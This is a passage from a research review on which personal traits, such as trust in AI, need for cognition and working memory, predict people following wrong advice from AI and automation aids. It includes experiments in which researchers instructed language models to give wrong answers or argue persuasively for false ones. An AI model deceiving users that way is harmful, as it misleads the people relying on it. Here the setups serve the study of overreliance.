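Need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking, did not predict use of AI (β = −0.07, p = 0.50). β is the estimated change in use as the trait score rises, and p is the probability of a result at least that far from zero if there were no relationship. People with a more favourable view of AI consulted it more often (β = 0.26, p < 0.001), whether or not they enjoyed thinking.

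In a separate sample of 600, people who disliked thinking expected assistance to save them more time than other people did. This gave them a stronger reason to ask for help, but in the first study, people who disliked thinking did not ask for it noticeably more often. Neither study tested whether people would accept a wrong answer.

### Following advice that is wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave measured both use and overreliance in the same people. They call adopting an AI system's answer without examining it "cognitive surrender." In three experiments, people solved seven cognitive reflection problems. In the first, 121 of the 359 participants worked alone, and the other 238 could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to give the correct answer to some problems, chosen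 at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time.

| | Consulted the assistant | Followed its answer after consulting it | Gave the correct final answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No assistant | – | – | 45.8% |
| Assistant was right | 54.4% | 92.7% | 71.0% |
| Assistant was wrong | 52.8% | 79.8% | 31.5% |

People adopted the assistant's wrong answer on about 42% of the problems for which it had one, which is the product of the first two figures in the bottom row. A disposition could lower that figure by making people consult the assistant less or by making them more critical of its answers when they did.

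Each standard deviation increase in trust in AI was associated with 1.64 times the odds of consulting the assistant and 3.47 times the odds of following a wrong answer (95% confidence interval 1.79 to 6.73). For example, multiplying the odds by 3.47 would raise the share of wrong answers a person follows from 80% to about 93%.

People with a higher need for cognition consulted the assistant less (odds ratio 0.65) and solved more of the problems for which it had a wrong answer (odds ratio 1.86). But among people who consulted it, need for cognition did not reliably predict whether they followed the wrong answer (odds ratio 0.74, with an interval from 0.36 to 1.51). That interval includes both a large protective effect and a harmful one.

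Enjoyment of thinking may therefore have helped mainly by keeping people away from the assistant. If so, it would do little for the family doctor, whose software displays warnings automatically, so the doctor can't avoid wrong advice by choosing not to open the program.

The second experiment involved 485 people, about half of whom had only 30 seconds for each problem. Trust again predicted whether people followed the assistant, with an odds ratio of about 2.5, but need for cognition did not (p = 0.16). This analysis combined right and wrong answers, so it is weaker evidence about overreliance than the first experiment.

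Across three experiments with 1,372 people, Shaw and Nave found that greater surrender to the assistant was associated with higher trust, lower need for cognition and lower fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). However, their main measure of surrender is how much more accurate people were when the assistant was right than when it was wrong. This difference depends on both how often people consulted the assistant and how often they followed its answers, so people with a lower need for cognition might show more surrender only because they consulted it more often.

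In the first experiment, people with higher fluid intelligence were much less likely to follow wrong answers (odds ratio 0.23), but fluid intelligence did not predict following in the second. The first experiment also measured need for closure, a dislike of uncertainty. People with higher scores adopted more of the assistant's answers, but this result was only just statistically significant.

In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) gave 50 computing students 14 Python programming problems, each with a suggestion from a chatbot. The students could not choose whether to consult the chatbot, but they could follow or disregard each suggestion. Eight suggestions were right, and six contained deliberate mistakes, such as a missing parenthesis or a faulty loop condition.

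Pitts and colleagues found no significant correlation between the overreliance rate and any trait or skill they measured beforehand, including need for cognition and general trust in AI. Need for cognition was correlated with appropriate reliance (r = 0.371), but that measure counts accepting right suggestions as well as rejecting wrong ones. Students with a higher need for cognition rejected fewer right suggestions (r = −0.312), which would raise their appropriate reliance even if they followed just as many wrong ones.

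This study was too small to rule out a modest effect. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, and the study would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about 70% of the time. The questionnaire items were also about enjoying programming problems and trying to solve them before seeking help. Students who agree with such statements probably program better, and programming knowledge had almost the same correlation with appropriate reliance (r = 0.370).

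In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested what happens when wrong advice comes with an argument. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer. Depending on the condition, the adviser argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four discussions.

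In the third experiment, the adviser always ended by arguing for a false answer to a question that the participant had answered correctly and with confidence. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time persuaded people in 48% of these final discussions, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. When people learned the correct answer after each discussion, the consistently wrong adviser succeeded only 21% of the time.

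These experiments also show how far stated trust can differ from behaviour. In the first, people with a consistently wrong adviser rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7. Yet it had just persuaded 61% of them on the final question, even though they had seen it fail four times. They were initially unsure of their answers to that question, which made them easier to persuade.

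Jones and colleagues pooled the first three experiments to examine individual differences. For each standard deviation increase in need for cognition, people were persuaded about 3.9 percentage points less often. After correction for testing ten subscales, this result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), but a similar result for changes in confidence was significant (p = 0.009). Feedback had a much larger effect, lowering the consistently wrong adviser's success by 27 points.

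The pooled analysis accounted for whether the adviser's answer was true, but it did not estimate the effect of need for cognition separately for right and wrong advice. People who are harder to persuade in general will follow less wrong advice but also reject more good advice. The result therefore suggests that need for cognition makes people more resistant to advice, but does not show that it makes them better at telling right advice from wrong.

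Resistance to good advice is the subject of Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, an October 2026 study of AI that sometimes declines to advise. In it, 455 people made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. One group received advice every time, and the other received none on two of the decisions. All the advice was sound. The researchers then compared how often people in each group changed their answer to the recommended one in the last two decisions:

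| | Advice every time | AI sometimes abstained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rated their own financial skill highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

People who consider themselves experts responded differently to abstention than everyone else did (p = 0.016). The pattern looks like a crossover interaction, but the drop of about five points among everyone else could be due to chance. The evidence therefore supports abstention for self-described experts more clearly than it supports constant advice for the rest.

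The study also doesn't measure overreliance, because none of the advice was wrong. The self-rated experts rejected sound recommendations, and might have rejected bad ones just as readily. Some of those rejections were harmless, since people who had already chosen one good option often saw a recommendation for another. People's beliefs about their own skill mattered, but their actual accuracy did not change how they responded to abstention.

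### Why the results conflict

The findings on need for cognition are the hardest to reconcile. People with higher scores consulted the assistant less in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, but not in the study by Yu and colleagues. Higher scorers were harder to persuade in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but Pitts and colleagues found no detectable difference in overreliance between students with higher and lower scores.

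Short questionnaires might hide a real effect, because a few questions measure a trait less precisely than many. Suppose the true correlation between a trait and overreliance is 0.30. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.70, where 1 means no measurement error, a researcher can expect to observe a correlation of about 0.25 (0.30 × √0.70). The effect would be harder to detect in a small study, but it would not disappear.

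The results don't vary consistently with questionnaire length, though. Yu and colleagues used six items and found no link with use, while Jones and colleagues used three and found less persuasion. Shaw and Nave's measure of trust also had three items, yet it showed the strongest association with overreliance.

Measuring behaviour may be a bigger problem. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the average participant with access to the assistant consulted it on only about two problems that it got wrong. Two cases are weak evidence of how one person usually responds to mistakes.

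Another explanation is that some tasks, such as good puzzles, may make even people who dislike thinking stop and think, so that their need for cognition scores no longer matter. Two of the studies partly test this. Shaw and Nave found that a time limit did not change the relationship between need for cognition and following the assistant. Yu and colleagues found that need for cognition did not predict use on either the easier or the harder versions of their tasks. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, need for cognition still made a difference even though everyone had to discuss the questions.

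These results count against the explanation, but only for short tasks that people do once. A doctor may see dozens of alerts in a day, most of them irrelevant. Enjoyment of thinking could matter more in that setting, or it could matter less because even people who like thinking don't enjoy checking so many alerts.

Differences in what the studies measured explain more of the conflict. A person can consult an assistant less often without getting better at catching its mistakes, or reject more wrong advice only because they reject more advice of every kind. Even studies of the same outcome sometimes disagree. Shaw and Nave measured whether people consulted an assistant, as did Yu and colleagues, but only Shaw and Nave found a link with need for cognition. People who like thinking may have been drawn to Shaw and Nave's puzzles but not to Yu and colleagues' tasks, such as naming a colour or checking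 a spelling. Chance could also account for much of the gap, because the estimates are imprecise.

For trust, the timing of the questionnaire probably matters most. Shaw and Nave asked about trust after people had finished the problems. Those who had accepted wrong answers in the first experiment received no feedback, so they may have rated AI more highly because they thought the assistant had served them well. Pitts and colleagues asked about trust before and after the task. General trust beforehand was not significantly correlated with overreliance, but trust in the chatbot afterwards was (r = 0.441).

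That pattern suggests that some of the association arises because overreliance increases trust. It doesn't show that all of it does, because the general questionnaire may have been a poor measure of how students would feel about this chatbot. Yu and colleagues also asked about attitude to AI at the end of their study, so the same caution applies there. A designer who wants to set up an aid in advance can only use answers that people give before they start.

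### Which dispositions predict overreliance

The ranking below is based on evidence that a disposition leads people to follow wrong advice. Evidence about stated trust or use only breaks ties.

| Rank | Disposition | Evidence on use | Evidence on overreliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Trust in AI | Higher trust went with more consulting (Shaw and Nave) | Strong association when measured after the task (Shaw and Nave), none detected when measured before it (Pitts and colleagues) |
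| 2 | Need for cognition | Less consulting in one experiment (Shaw and Nave), no link in another study (Yu and colleagues) | No reliable link (Shaw and Nave; Pitts and colleagues), but somewhat less persuasion by right and wrong advice combined (Jones and colleagues) |
| 3 | Attitude to AI | A favourable attitude went with more use (Yu and colleagues) | Not measured |
| 4 | Complacency potential and cognitive reflection | No clear evidence | No direct evidence |
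| 5 | Big Five traits | Varied results for technology in general, no effect of conscientiousness or extraversion on use of a screener (Drzakowski) | Not measured |

Complacency potential and cognitive reflection share fourth place because they are plausible but largely untested predictors of people's errors with an aid. Hass used part of the complacency scale to measure stated trust, and Shaw and Nave used cognitive reflection problems as the task, so neither study shows whether people's scores predict their errors. The Big Five rank lower because Drzakowski tested whether two of them affected how people used and monitored an aid and found no effect.

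The gap between trust and need for cognition, the two top-ranked factors, is smaller than the odds ratio of 3.47 suggests. Trust is the only factor strongly associated with following wrong advice, but it may partly result from following that advice. Need for cognition is more plausibly a stable trait, but its clearest benefit, that people consult the aid less, disappears when the aid gives advice unasked. A clinic could not yet use a questionnaire on either factor to identify the doctors who will miss the software's mistakes.

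## Attention, memory, confidence and experience

A doctor who enjoys thinking and distrusts software can still miss a dangerous drug interaction if a phone call interrupts the check. Willingness to check helps only people who also have the attention, memory and knowledge to do it well. Tests can measure some of these capacities directly, so they might give designers a firmer basis for fitting an aid to its user than personality questionnaires do.

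### How other tasks crowd out checking

Working memory is the information a person can hold in mind and use at one moment. *Augmentation or erosion?* puts its capacity at about four items. To check a warning, the family doctor may need to remember two drug names, a dose and a kidney test result while reading the reference work. If the patient asks a question, the doctor may forget one of the four and have to start again, or may accept the warning without checking it to save time.

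Attention is limited too. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that complacency under divided attention affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not prevent it. Failing to check an aid that is usually right rarely has visible consequences, so people have little reason to notice the lapse.

In two experiments reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule while doing two other tasks. An aid diagnosed faults, and the students could click on gauges to verify each diagnosis. In the first experiment, they opened more than 90% of the gauges they needed, although students with the most automated aid skipped some of the more laborious checks. When the aid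 eventually made a wrong diagnosis, 18 students followed it. Seven of them had skipped a necessary check, but the other 11 had looked at everything they needed to reject it.

In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had responded to a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the gauges had shown. Eleven of the 88 students had followed the aid. Of these, six had skipped checks, four had opened every necessary gauge but could not report the readings correctly, and only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Inattention can therefore make people check less, and less effectively. Prompting users to open the gauges would address only the skipped checks.

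### Working memory and wrong advice

If checking advice uses up working memory, wrong advice should do the most harm to people who have less of it. Rovira, Pak and McLaughlin (2016), in *Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust*, tested this with automation that took over different amounts of the work. At the low end, an aid might only organise the information, while at the high end it recommends what to do. Taking over more of the work improved performance when the automation was right, but made it worse when the automation was wrong, especially for people with lower working memory, who also trusted the automation more.

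The result suggests giving people with less working memory an aid that lays out the evidence without recommending an answer. Whether that would reduce their errors depends on how often the aid is wrong, because they would also lose its correct recommendations. Other experiments have found no link between working memory and complacency, so designers cannot yet rely on the relationship.

Working memory tends to decline with age, and researchers have suspected that this explains why older people depend too much on automation. Pak, McLaughlin and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of individual differences in working memory in older adults*, found only partial support for this. Older adults with more working memory performed better than those with less when the automation was right, but they all performed poorly when it was wrong, so a memory test would not have identified the users most at risk.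 Pak and colleagues recommend making it obvious to older users whether the automation is correct and helping them recover when it fails, both of which designers can do without knowing anything about the individual user.

### A gene linked to automation bias

Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, looked for a biological source of these differences. The DBH gene affects an enzyme that converts dopamine to norepinephrine, and both chemicals influence working memory. The researchers chose 100 people from 795 whose DNA they had analysed, 50 with variants linked to low enzyme activity and 50 with variants linked to high activity.

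Participants had ten seconds to identify the most dangerous enemy unit on a map and choose a friendly unit to engage it. They first worked alone, then with an aid that was always right, and finally with one that was right 80% of the time. Before deciding, they could click a button to see the distances behind each recommendation. The table shows how often they chose correctly without the aid and with the imperfect one:

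| | Without the aid | Aid was right | Aid was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low enzyme activity | 83.9% | 90.8% | 86.5% |
| High enzyme activity | 82.5% | 90.6% | 75.4% |

When the advice was wrong, the high-activity group scored about seven points below its unaided accuracy, while the low-activity group scored slightly above its own. Practice may have raised the later scores in both groups, but it cannot easily explain the difference between the groups.

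The low-activity group also checked wrong advice more than twice as often as the high-activity group, although both groups checked right advice equally rarely. The people who resisted wrong advice therefore checked selectively, and they seem to have clicked the button after noticing that something looked off. Under the simple model of errors, however, people would check right and wrong advice equally often.

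The genetic result needs to be treated with caution. Group membership accounted for about 12% of the variation in accuracy when the advice was wrong, whereas a single common variant typically accounts for far less than 1% in very large studies of psychological traits. Comparing genetic extremes exaggerates the difference among ordinary users, and small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. Parasuraman and colleagues call for replication, and note that research on COMT, another gene that affects dopamine, has found weak and inconsistent links with working memory. *Balancing Risk and Reward*, a review of dopamine's role in economic decisions, also reports that the effects of such variants depend on sex, context and task.

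Parasuraman and colleagues suspect that the gene acts through working memory, but they did not measure working memory in these participants. If they are right, a designer would learn more from a memory test than from a DNA sample. Few doctors would want to give their employer a DNA sample or take a memory test for them.

### Attentional control and the type of mistake

Designers of warning software have to choose how sensitive to make it, trading missed dangers against false alarms. This setting is easy to change, so designers could use it to fit an aid to each user if different people did better with different settings.

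Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, found signs that they do. In their experiment, also reported in *Ergonomics* (Chen and Terrence, 2009), 24 students each played the gunner in a military vehicle. The students had to find ten enemy soldiers in each of three 15-minute scenarios while operating a robot and answering a spoken question every 33 seconds. An aid signalled the direction of possible targets with an icon on the screen and vibrations around the waist.

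Half the students had an aid prone to false alarms, which detected all ten soldiers but also gave eight alerts when nobody was there. The others had an aid prone to misses, which detected only two of the ten soldiers and never gave a false alarm. Each aid was right 60% of the time, counting the times it was correctly silent.

Before the task, students completed a questionnaire on attentional control, which covers how well people say they can concentrate despite distractions and switch between tasks. Averaged over the three scenarios, they found the following shares of the enemy soldiers:

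| | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower attentional control | 73% (5 students) | 50% (7 students) |
| Higher attentional control | 60% (7 students) | 62% (5 students) |

The effect of the type of aid depended significantly on students' attentional control (F(1, 16) = 7.36, p < 0.05). Students with lower attentional control did about 24 points better with the aid prone to false alarms. Those with higher control did about two points better with the other aid, which is far too little to establish a crossover interaction in groups this small.

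The statistical test also separated students by spatial ability. Giving those subgroups equal weight makes the reversal look much larger, at 83% against 49% for students with lower attentional control and 53% against 70% for the rest. But two of the eight subgroups contained only one student, so one student has half the weight in the 83% figure and another has half the weight in the 70% figure.

Chen and Terrence argue that students with lower attentional control relied on the aid because they found it hard to do several tasks at once. They acted on its alerts, which led them to every soldier when the aid was prone to false alarms, but they also assumed nobody was there when it gave no alert. Students with higher control tended to ignore alerts from an aid that was often wrong and to search for themselves when it gave few alerts. Even so, the two groups did not differ significantly in how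 much they said they trusted the aid.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment had no condition without an aid. Students with lower attentional control may have missed soldiers because three tasks were too many for them, whether or not they relied on the aid's silence. Assuming all students found both of the soldiers that the miss-prone aid signalled, those with lower control found about three of the other eight themselves, and those with higher control found about four.

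Performance with the robot showed a similar pattern (F(1, 16) = 4.80, p < 0.05). Chen and Terrence also report a significant interaction for spotting civilians, whom neither aid signalled, but their F value (3.60) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08.

Differences between users could help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether misses or false alarms are worse. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a study of pilots, concluded that systems prone to misses were harmful and that a higher rate of false alarms could be justified. An experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, which Chen and Terrence cite, found that false alarms did more harm overall.

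The result suggests that the prescribing software should give more sensitive warnings to a doctor who has trouble dividing attention. But a gunner can dismiss a false alarm by looking, whereas a doctor who believes one withholds a drug the patient needs. Chen and Terrence counted the targets that students found but did not measure the harm from acting on false alarms. Their aids were also less accurate than most that a clinic would accept. They cite a research synthesis in which aids that were right less than about 70% of the time were worse than no aid.

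### Confidence in one's own judgement

Whether people rely on an aid also depends on how confident they are in their own judgement. According to Chen and Terrence, Lee and Moray found in the early 1990s that operators used automation more when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and tended to work manually when their self-confidence was higher.

Suppose a trainee doctor rates the software at 6 out of 10 and their own judgement at 4, while a senior colleague rates the software at 7 and their own judgement at 9. The colleague trusts the software more but, on Lee and Moray's account, relies on it less. A questionnaire that measured only trust in machines would therefore wrongly suggest that the colleague relies on the software more.

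Goddard looked for this trade-off in her prescribing experiment. In it, 26 general practitioners each answered 20 cases before and after seeing advice that was right 70% of the time. Doctors with high trust in the simulated software and low confidence changed the most answers, and those with low trust and high confidence changed the fewest. Of the two, only trust had a significant effect.

Goddard concluded that her results did not support a trade-off between trust and confidence, partly because the two did not interact. But if reliance depends on the difference between them, each can have its own effect without any interaction. With only 26 doctors, the experiment could also have missed a real effect of confidence.

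Confidence mattered more clearly from case to case. Among doctors who changed any answers, confidence before seeing the advice averaged 3.76 on a six-point scale in the cases where they switched and 4.5 in those where they did not. Labelling a doctor "confident" would miss this variation, because the same doctor may be sure about antibiotics and unsure about heart drugs.

A later experiment separated confidence before advice from confidence after it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with predictions from a real AI system, about half of which were highly accurate. The researchers scored reliance from 0 to 1 by comparing the second estimate's distance from the first with its distance from the AI's prediction.

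| | Change in reliance score | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One step up in experience, on a four-step scale | −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.02 |
| One point more confidence without AI, on a five-point scale | −0.03 | −0.07 to 0.00 |
| One point more confidence with AI, on a five-point scale | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.12 |

Confidence without AI had a small, borderline significant effect (p = 0.050). Confidence during AI use had a larger association, but the causation may be reversed, because experts rated their confidence after seeing the prediction. Someone who settles on an answer close to the AI's may feel surer because the two agree.

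Another weakness of the score is that it ignores the direction in which an estimate changes. Suppose an expert first estimates 30%, the AI predicts 50%, and the expert's second estimate is 20%. The score is 0.25, even though the expert has moved away from the AI. People whose estimates vary more from one occasion to the next can therefore seem more reliant on the AI. If experienced and confident experts are more consistent, that would account for part of their lower scores.

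Reliance in this study also included moving towards correct predictions. Rosbach and colleagues separately counted negative consultations, in which an expert moved from the correct side of a threshold to the wrong side after a wrong prediction. They used the 25% tumour-cell threshold that one kind of DNA test requires. There were 38 negative consultations in 560 assessments (about 7%), and in 29 assessments the AI corrected a mistake. They did not test whether confidence or experience predicted negative consultations, so the figures in the table do not isolate overreliance.

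### Experience and age

In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists were less than three percentage points more accurate than inexperienced ones when the AI was right, but about 26 points more accurate when it was wrong. A hospital that assessed its radiologists only on cases the AI got right would see almost no difference between the two groups.

Every reading came with an AI suggestion, so the experiment does not show how many of these mammograms each group would have misread without the AI. Some of the gap between the groups under wrong advice may reflect better reading rather than better resistance to the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats evidence from simulated reading experiments as a reason to investigate, not as proof of the effect's size in practice.

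The doctors in Goddard's experiment had between 2 and 40 years of clinical experience. Those with more experience changed fewer answers after seeing the advice (Rs = −0.61, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking), but experience was not significantly correlated with prescribing accuracy before or after the advice.

Resisting the advice hurt accuracy because the software was right more often than not. Across all doctors, advice turned 68 wrong answers into right ones and 27 right answers into wrong ones, raising accuracy from 50.4% to 58.3%. Less experienced doctors made more of the harmful changes, but the difference was not significant. The experiment therefore shows that more experienced doctors relied less on the advice, but not that they relied on it more appropriately.

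Age was even less informative in Goddard's study. Doctors aged 26 to 45 and those aged 46 to 65 did not differ significantly in how often they changed their answers or made harmful changes. Older doctors usually have more experience, which may protect them from errors, but less working memory, which may make errors more likely. A sample of 26 is too small to separate these effects, and a designer who used age as a substitute for experience or working memory could easily choose the wrong setting.

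### What stays stable and what changes

Working memory capacity is the best candidate for a setting that rarely needs updating for each user, because an adult's capacity usually changes slowly. But its effect depends on the situation. Drews and Musters (2015), in *Individual differences in interrupted task performance*, found that interruptions during a spatial navigation task did more harm to people with low working memory capacity. This suggests that protecting doctors from interruptions could help the same people as a version of the software adapted to low working memory capacity.

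Pressure can also remove the advantage of a large working memory. Beilock and DeCaro (2007) gave people maths problems that rewarded demanding, multi-step strategies. People with more working memory normally did better, but under pressure they used simpler shortcuts and became less accurate. On other problems, where a shortcut worked best, people with less working memory outperformed those with more when there was no pressure. A working-memory test taken in a quiet room might therefore be a poor guide to who will catch the software's mistakes in a busy clinic.

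Attentional control may be fairly stable too, but Chen and Terrence measured it once, with a questionnaire. They recommend adding tests of how well people actually switch between tasks. Confidence is a poor basis for a permanent setting because it varies so much between cases.

Time pressure also changes reliance. A ten-second countdown raised the pathology experts' average reliance score from 0.48 to 0.54, about the same increase as with one step less experience. Rosbach and colleagues found negative consultations in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. But the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. A laboratory could address this by giving its staff more time.

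Expertise can decline as well as grow, so software that adjusts to a doctor's expertise would have to allow for both. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. Because the study used a before-and-after design, other explanations for the drop are possible.

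Seeing an aid fail can change people's behaviour within hours. In the second life-support experiment, Manzey and colleagues let half of the 88 students see the aid make a wrong diagnosis early on. When the aid failed at the end of the session, 2 of these 44 students followed it (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before (20.4%). Whether the aid had given 5 or 20 correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference. In the longer session, students who saw an early failure trusted the aid less and then slowly regained trust, but they kept checking more thoroughly.

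The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only 11 errors in total, and the experiment did not test whether the benefit lasts for months. General instruction may be less effective, since *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. A clinic could include a planned failure in every doctor's introduction to the prescribing software without first measuring memory, attention or confidence.

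## Matching displays to cognitive style

In theory, cognitive style is how a person prefers to think, and no style is better than another overall, whereas a higher score on a test of memory or attention means greater ability. If so, a display that helps one doctor catch the software's mistakes could hinder another, and each doctor should get the display that suits them. Researchers pursued this idea through the 1970s and 1980s, mostly in studies of management information systems, the software that reports a company's data to its managers.

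*Management Information Systems Design Implications*, Thomas's 1987 master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, traces the idea of matching displays to cognitive style to a 1973 article by Mason and Mitroff, who argued that managers need information "geared to their psychology not to that of their designers". To achieve this, Bariff and Lusk proposed in *Cognitive and Personality Tests for the Design of Management Information Systems* (1977) that companies changing their systems first test users' cognitive styles, along with traits such as resistance to change and tolerance of stress. Zmud's 1979 review, *Individual Differences and MIS Success*, reports that researchers had by then studied differences between users far more than any other influence on whether such systems succeeded.

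### The styles and their tests

Researchers never settled on a list of cognitive styles. In *Effects of Expertise and Cognitive Style on Information Use*, a study for the US Army, Michel and Riedel (1988) found agreement only that cognitive style has more than one dimension, and they cite a 1978 review that named ten. Three ways of classifying people recur in the research on information systems.

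Field dependence is how strongly an object's surroundings affect the way a person sees it. A field-independent doctor would easily pick out one abnormal result on a crowded page, while a field-dependent doctor would be more likely to take in the page as a whole. Researchers usually measured field dependence with the Embedded Figures Test, in which people look for a simple shape hidden in a complex drawing. Researchers often called high scorers "analytic", but the test has right answers, so it may measure an ability rather than a preference.

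People with an analytic style solve problems by breaking them into parts and working through the details, while people with a heuristic style look at the whole problem and rely more on experience and common sense. Researchers also disputed the tests for these styles. Zmud objected that the test used in a well-known series of studies, the Minnesota Experiments, did not cover the full breadth of the analytic-heuristic dimension. Chervany and Dickson, two of the experimenters, responded in 1978 with *On the Validity of the Analytic-Heuristic Instrument Utilized in "The Minnesota Experiments"*.

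The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator is a questionnaire based on Carl Jung's theory of personality. It covers four pairs of preferences, and Thomas, following Mason and Mitroff, used the two most relevant to solving problems. When taking in information, sensing types want specific facts, while intuitive types look for patterns and possibilities. When making decisions, thinking types use impersonal logic, while feeling types give more weight to personal values. Combining the pairs gives four types. For example, a sensing-thinking doctor might want the exact result of each kidney test, while an intuitive-thinking doctor might want the trend. Because the questionnaire assigns everyone to one side of each pair, two people with nearly identical answers can end up as opposite types.

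Studies that used different tests of cognitive style did not reach similar findings. According to Michel and Riedel, Zmud's review included one study in which people with a systematic style preferred more information and another in which they preferred less. Findings about cognitive complexity were more consistent. People who thought in more complex ways searched for more information, considered more alternatives and took longer to decide, but were less confident in their judgement. These findings concern how people reach decisions, and Michel and Riedel found little evidence that style affected the quality of the decisions.

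### What would prove a matching claim

Michel and Riedel require both a crossover interaction, in which each kind of user does better with a different design, and a way for the designer to predict which design each user needs. Evidence that users differ or prefer different displays is not enough.

Suppose a researcher suspects that analytic doctors make fewer prescribing errors when the software shows kidney results in a table, and that heuristic doctors make fewer when it shows a graph. A fair test would have four steps:

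1. Measure each doctor's style before the experiment begins.
2. Within each style group, assign half the doctors to the table and half to the graph at random. If doctors chose for themselves, the more skilled ones might favour the same display and make it look better than it is.
3. Give everyone the same cases and score them in the same way. To measure automation errors, the software's advice has to be wrong in some of the cases.
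4. Compare the two displays separately within each group.

The table shows two possible results, with invented error rates:

| Possible result | Doctors | Errors with a table | Errors with a graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crossover interaction | Analytic | 10% | 20% |
| | Heuristic | 20% | 10% |
| One design best for everyone | Analytic | 12% | 10% |
| | Heuristic | 30% | 14% |

In the crossover, the best display depends on the doctor. If the clinic has equal numbers of each type of doctor, giving everyone the same display produces a 15% error rate, whichever display it chooses. Matching the display to each doctor lowers the rate to 10%.

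In the other case, the graph cuts errors by 16 percentage points for heuristic doctors and by two points for analytic ones. Both groups do better with the graph, so a style test could not improve on the 12% error rate from giving it to everyone. A statistical test could still find a significant interaction between style and display, which a researcher might wrongly take as support for matching.

Even a real crossover would not prove that cognitive style caused it, because researchers can assign displays at random but not styles. If most of the heuristic doctors were the most experienced, experience could explain why they did better with graphs. The clinic could still use the style test to choose displays, but its choices might go out of date as the younger doctors gained experience.

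### What the experiments found

Lusk and Kersnick came close to this design in 1979 with a large sample. In *The Effect of Cognitive Style and Report Format on Task Performance*, they used the Embedded Figures Test to sort 403 people into high and low analytics. Everyone saw five reports based on the same data and ranked them by how difficult they expected each to be. They then answered 20 questions using one of the reports. From easiest to hardest, both groups ranked them as follows:

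1. the raw data
2. a table of percentages
3. a histogram, or bar chart, of the raw data
4. a cumulative graph of the raw data
5. a cumulative graph of the percentages

High analytics did better than low analytics with all five reports. Both groups did worse the harder they ranked a report, so both did best with the raw data. Thomas lists among the study's conclusions that giving the two groups different reports would not improve performance. The consistent advantage of high analytics also suggests that the Embedded Figures Test measured ability.

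Lusk and Kersnick suggest that designers choose the report that users expect to find easiest. That worked for the one kind of task in this experiment, but it may fail for tasks that suit graphs if users generally prefer tables, as Vessey and Galletta's students did.

Better evidence for matching comes from a 1981 experiment by Lucas, which Thomas describes. Lucas classified middle and upper-level managers as heuristic or analytic. Heuristic managers were more accurate with graphs than with tables, while analytic managers showed no significant difference. Style therefore seemed to affect how much a graph helped. But a company would not have needed to test its managers' styles, because it could have given everyone graphs without detectably reducing the analytic managers' accuracy.

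Thomas looked for a relationship between Myers-Briggs type and display among 64 graduate students. Each solved seven problems that differed only in their numbers and in how the numbers appeared: as a line, bar or pie chart, as one of these charts with a table, or as a table alone. Thomas randomised the order so that practice would not favour any display. He found no significant relationship between type and display, although he thought that trends in the data pointed to one. Those trends deserve little weight because more than half of the students were sensing-thinking types and only four were intuitive-feeling types, so one unusual student could have considerably changed the intuitive-feeling average.

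Michel and Riedel studied what people chose to look at when nobody assigned them a display. Sixteen Army officers each planned one offensive and one defensive mission using a computer database, and the system recorded every item they viewed. Eight were lieutenant colonels who taught at the Army's staff college, and eight were majors studying there.

Experience predicted which information the officers used, but scores on the Embedded Figures Test did not. The instructors looked at fewer items than the students and relied more on summaries. Officers also varied in what they looked at from one session to the next, which is hard to explain if cognitive style is strong and stable. They still made very similar plans, so even large differences in how people use information may not require different displays.

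Michel and Riedel studied only 16 officers, so they could easily have missed a modest effect of cognitive style. They also acknowledge the objection from personality research that a single occasion is a poor measure of how someone usually behaves. Averaging each officer's choices over many tasks might have revealed a preference that two sessions could not reveal. But a preference that emerges only after many tasks would be of limited use to a designer trying to prevent an error on the next task.

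Green and Hughes (1986), in *Effects of Decision Support Systems Training and Cognitive Style*, varied the training instead of the display. They tested 63 managers before and after training in a program for building decision aids. The effect of the type of training on how managers first used the program depended on their cognitive style. Green and Hughes conclude that the appropriate type of training should make effective use more likely.

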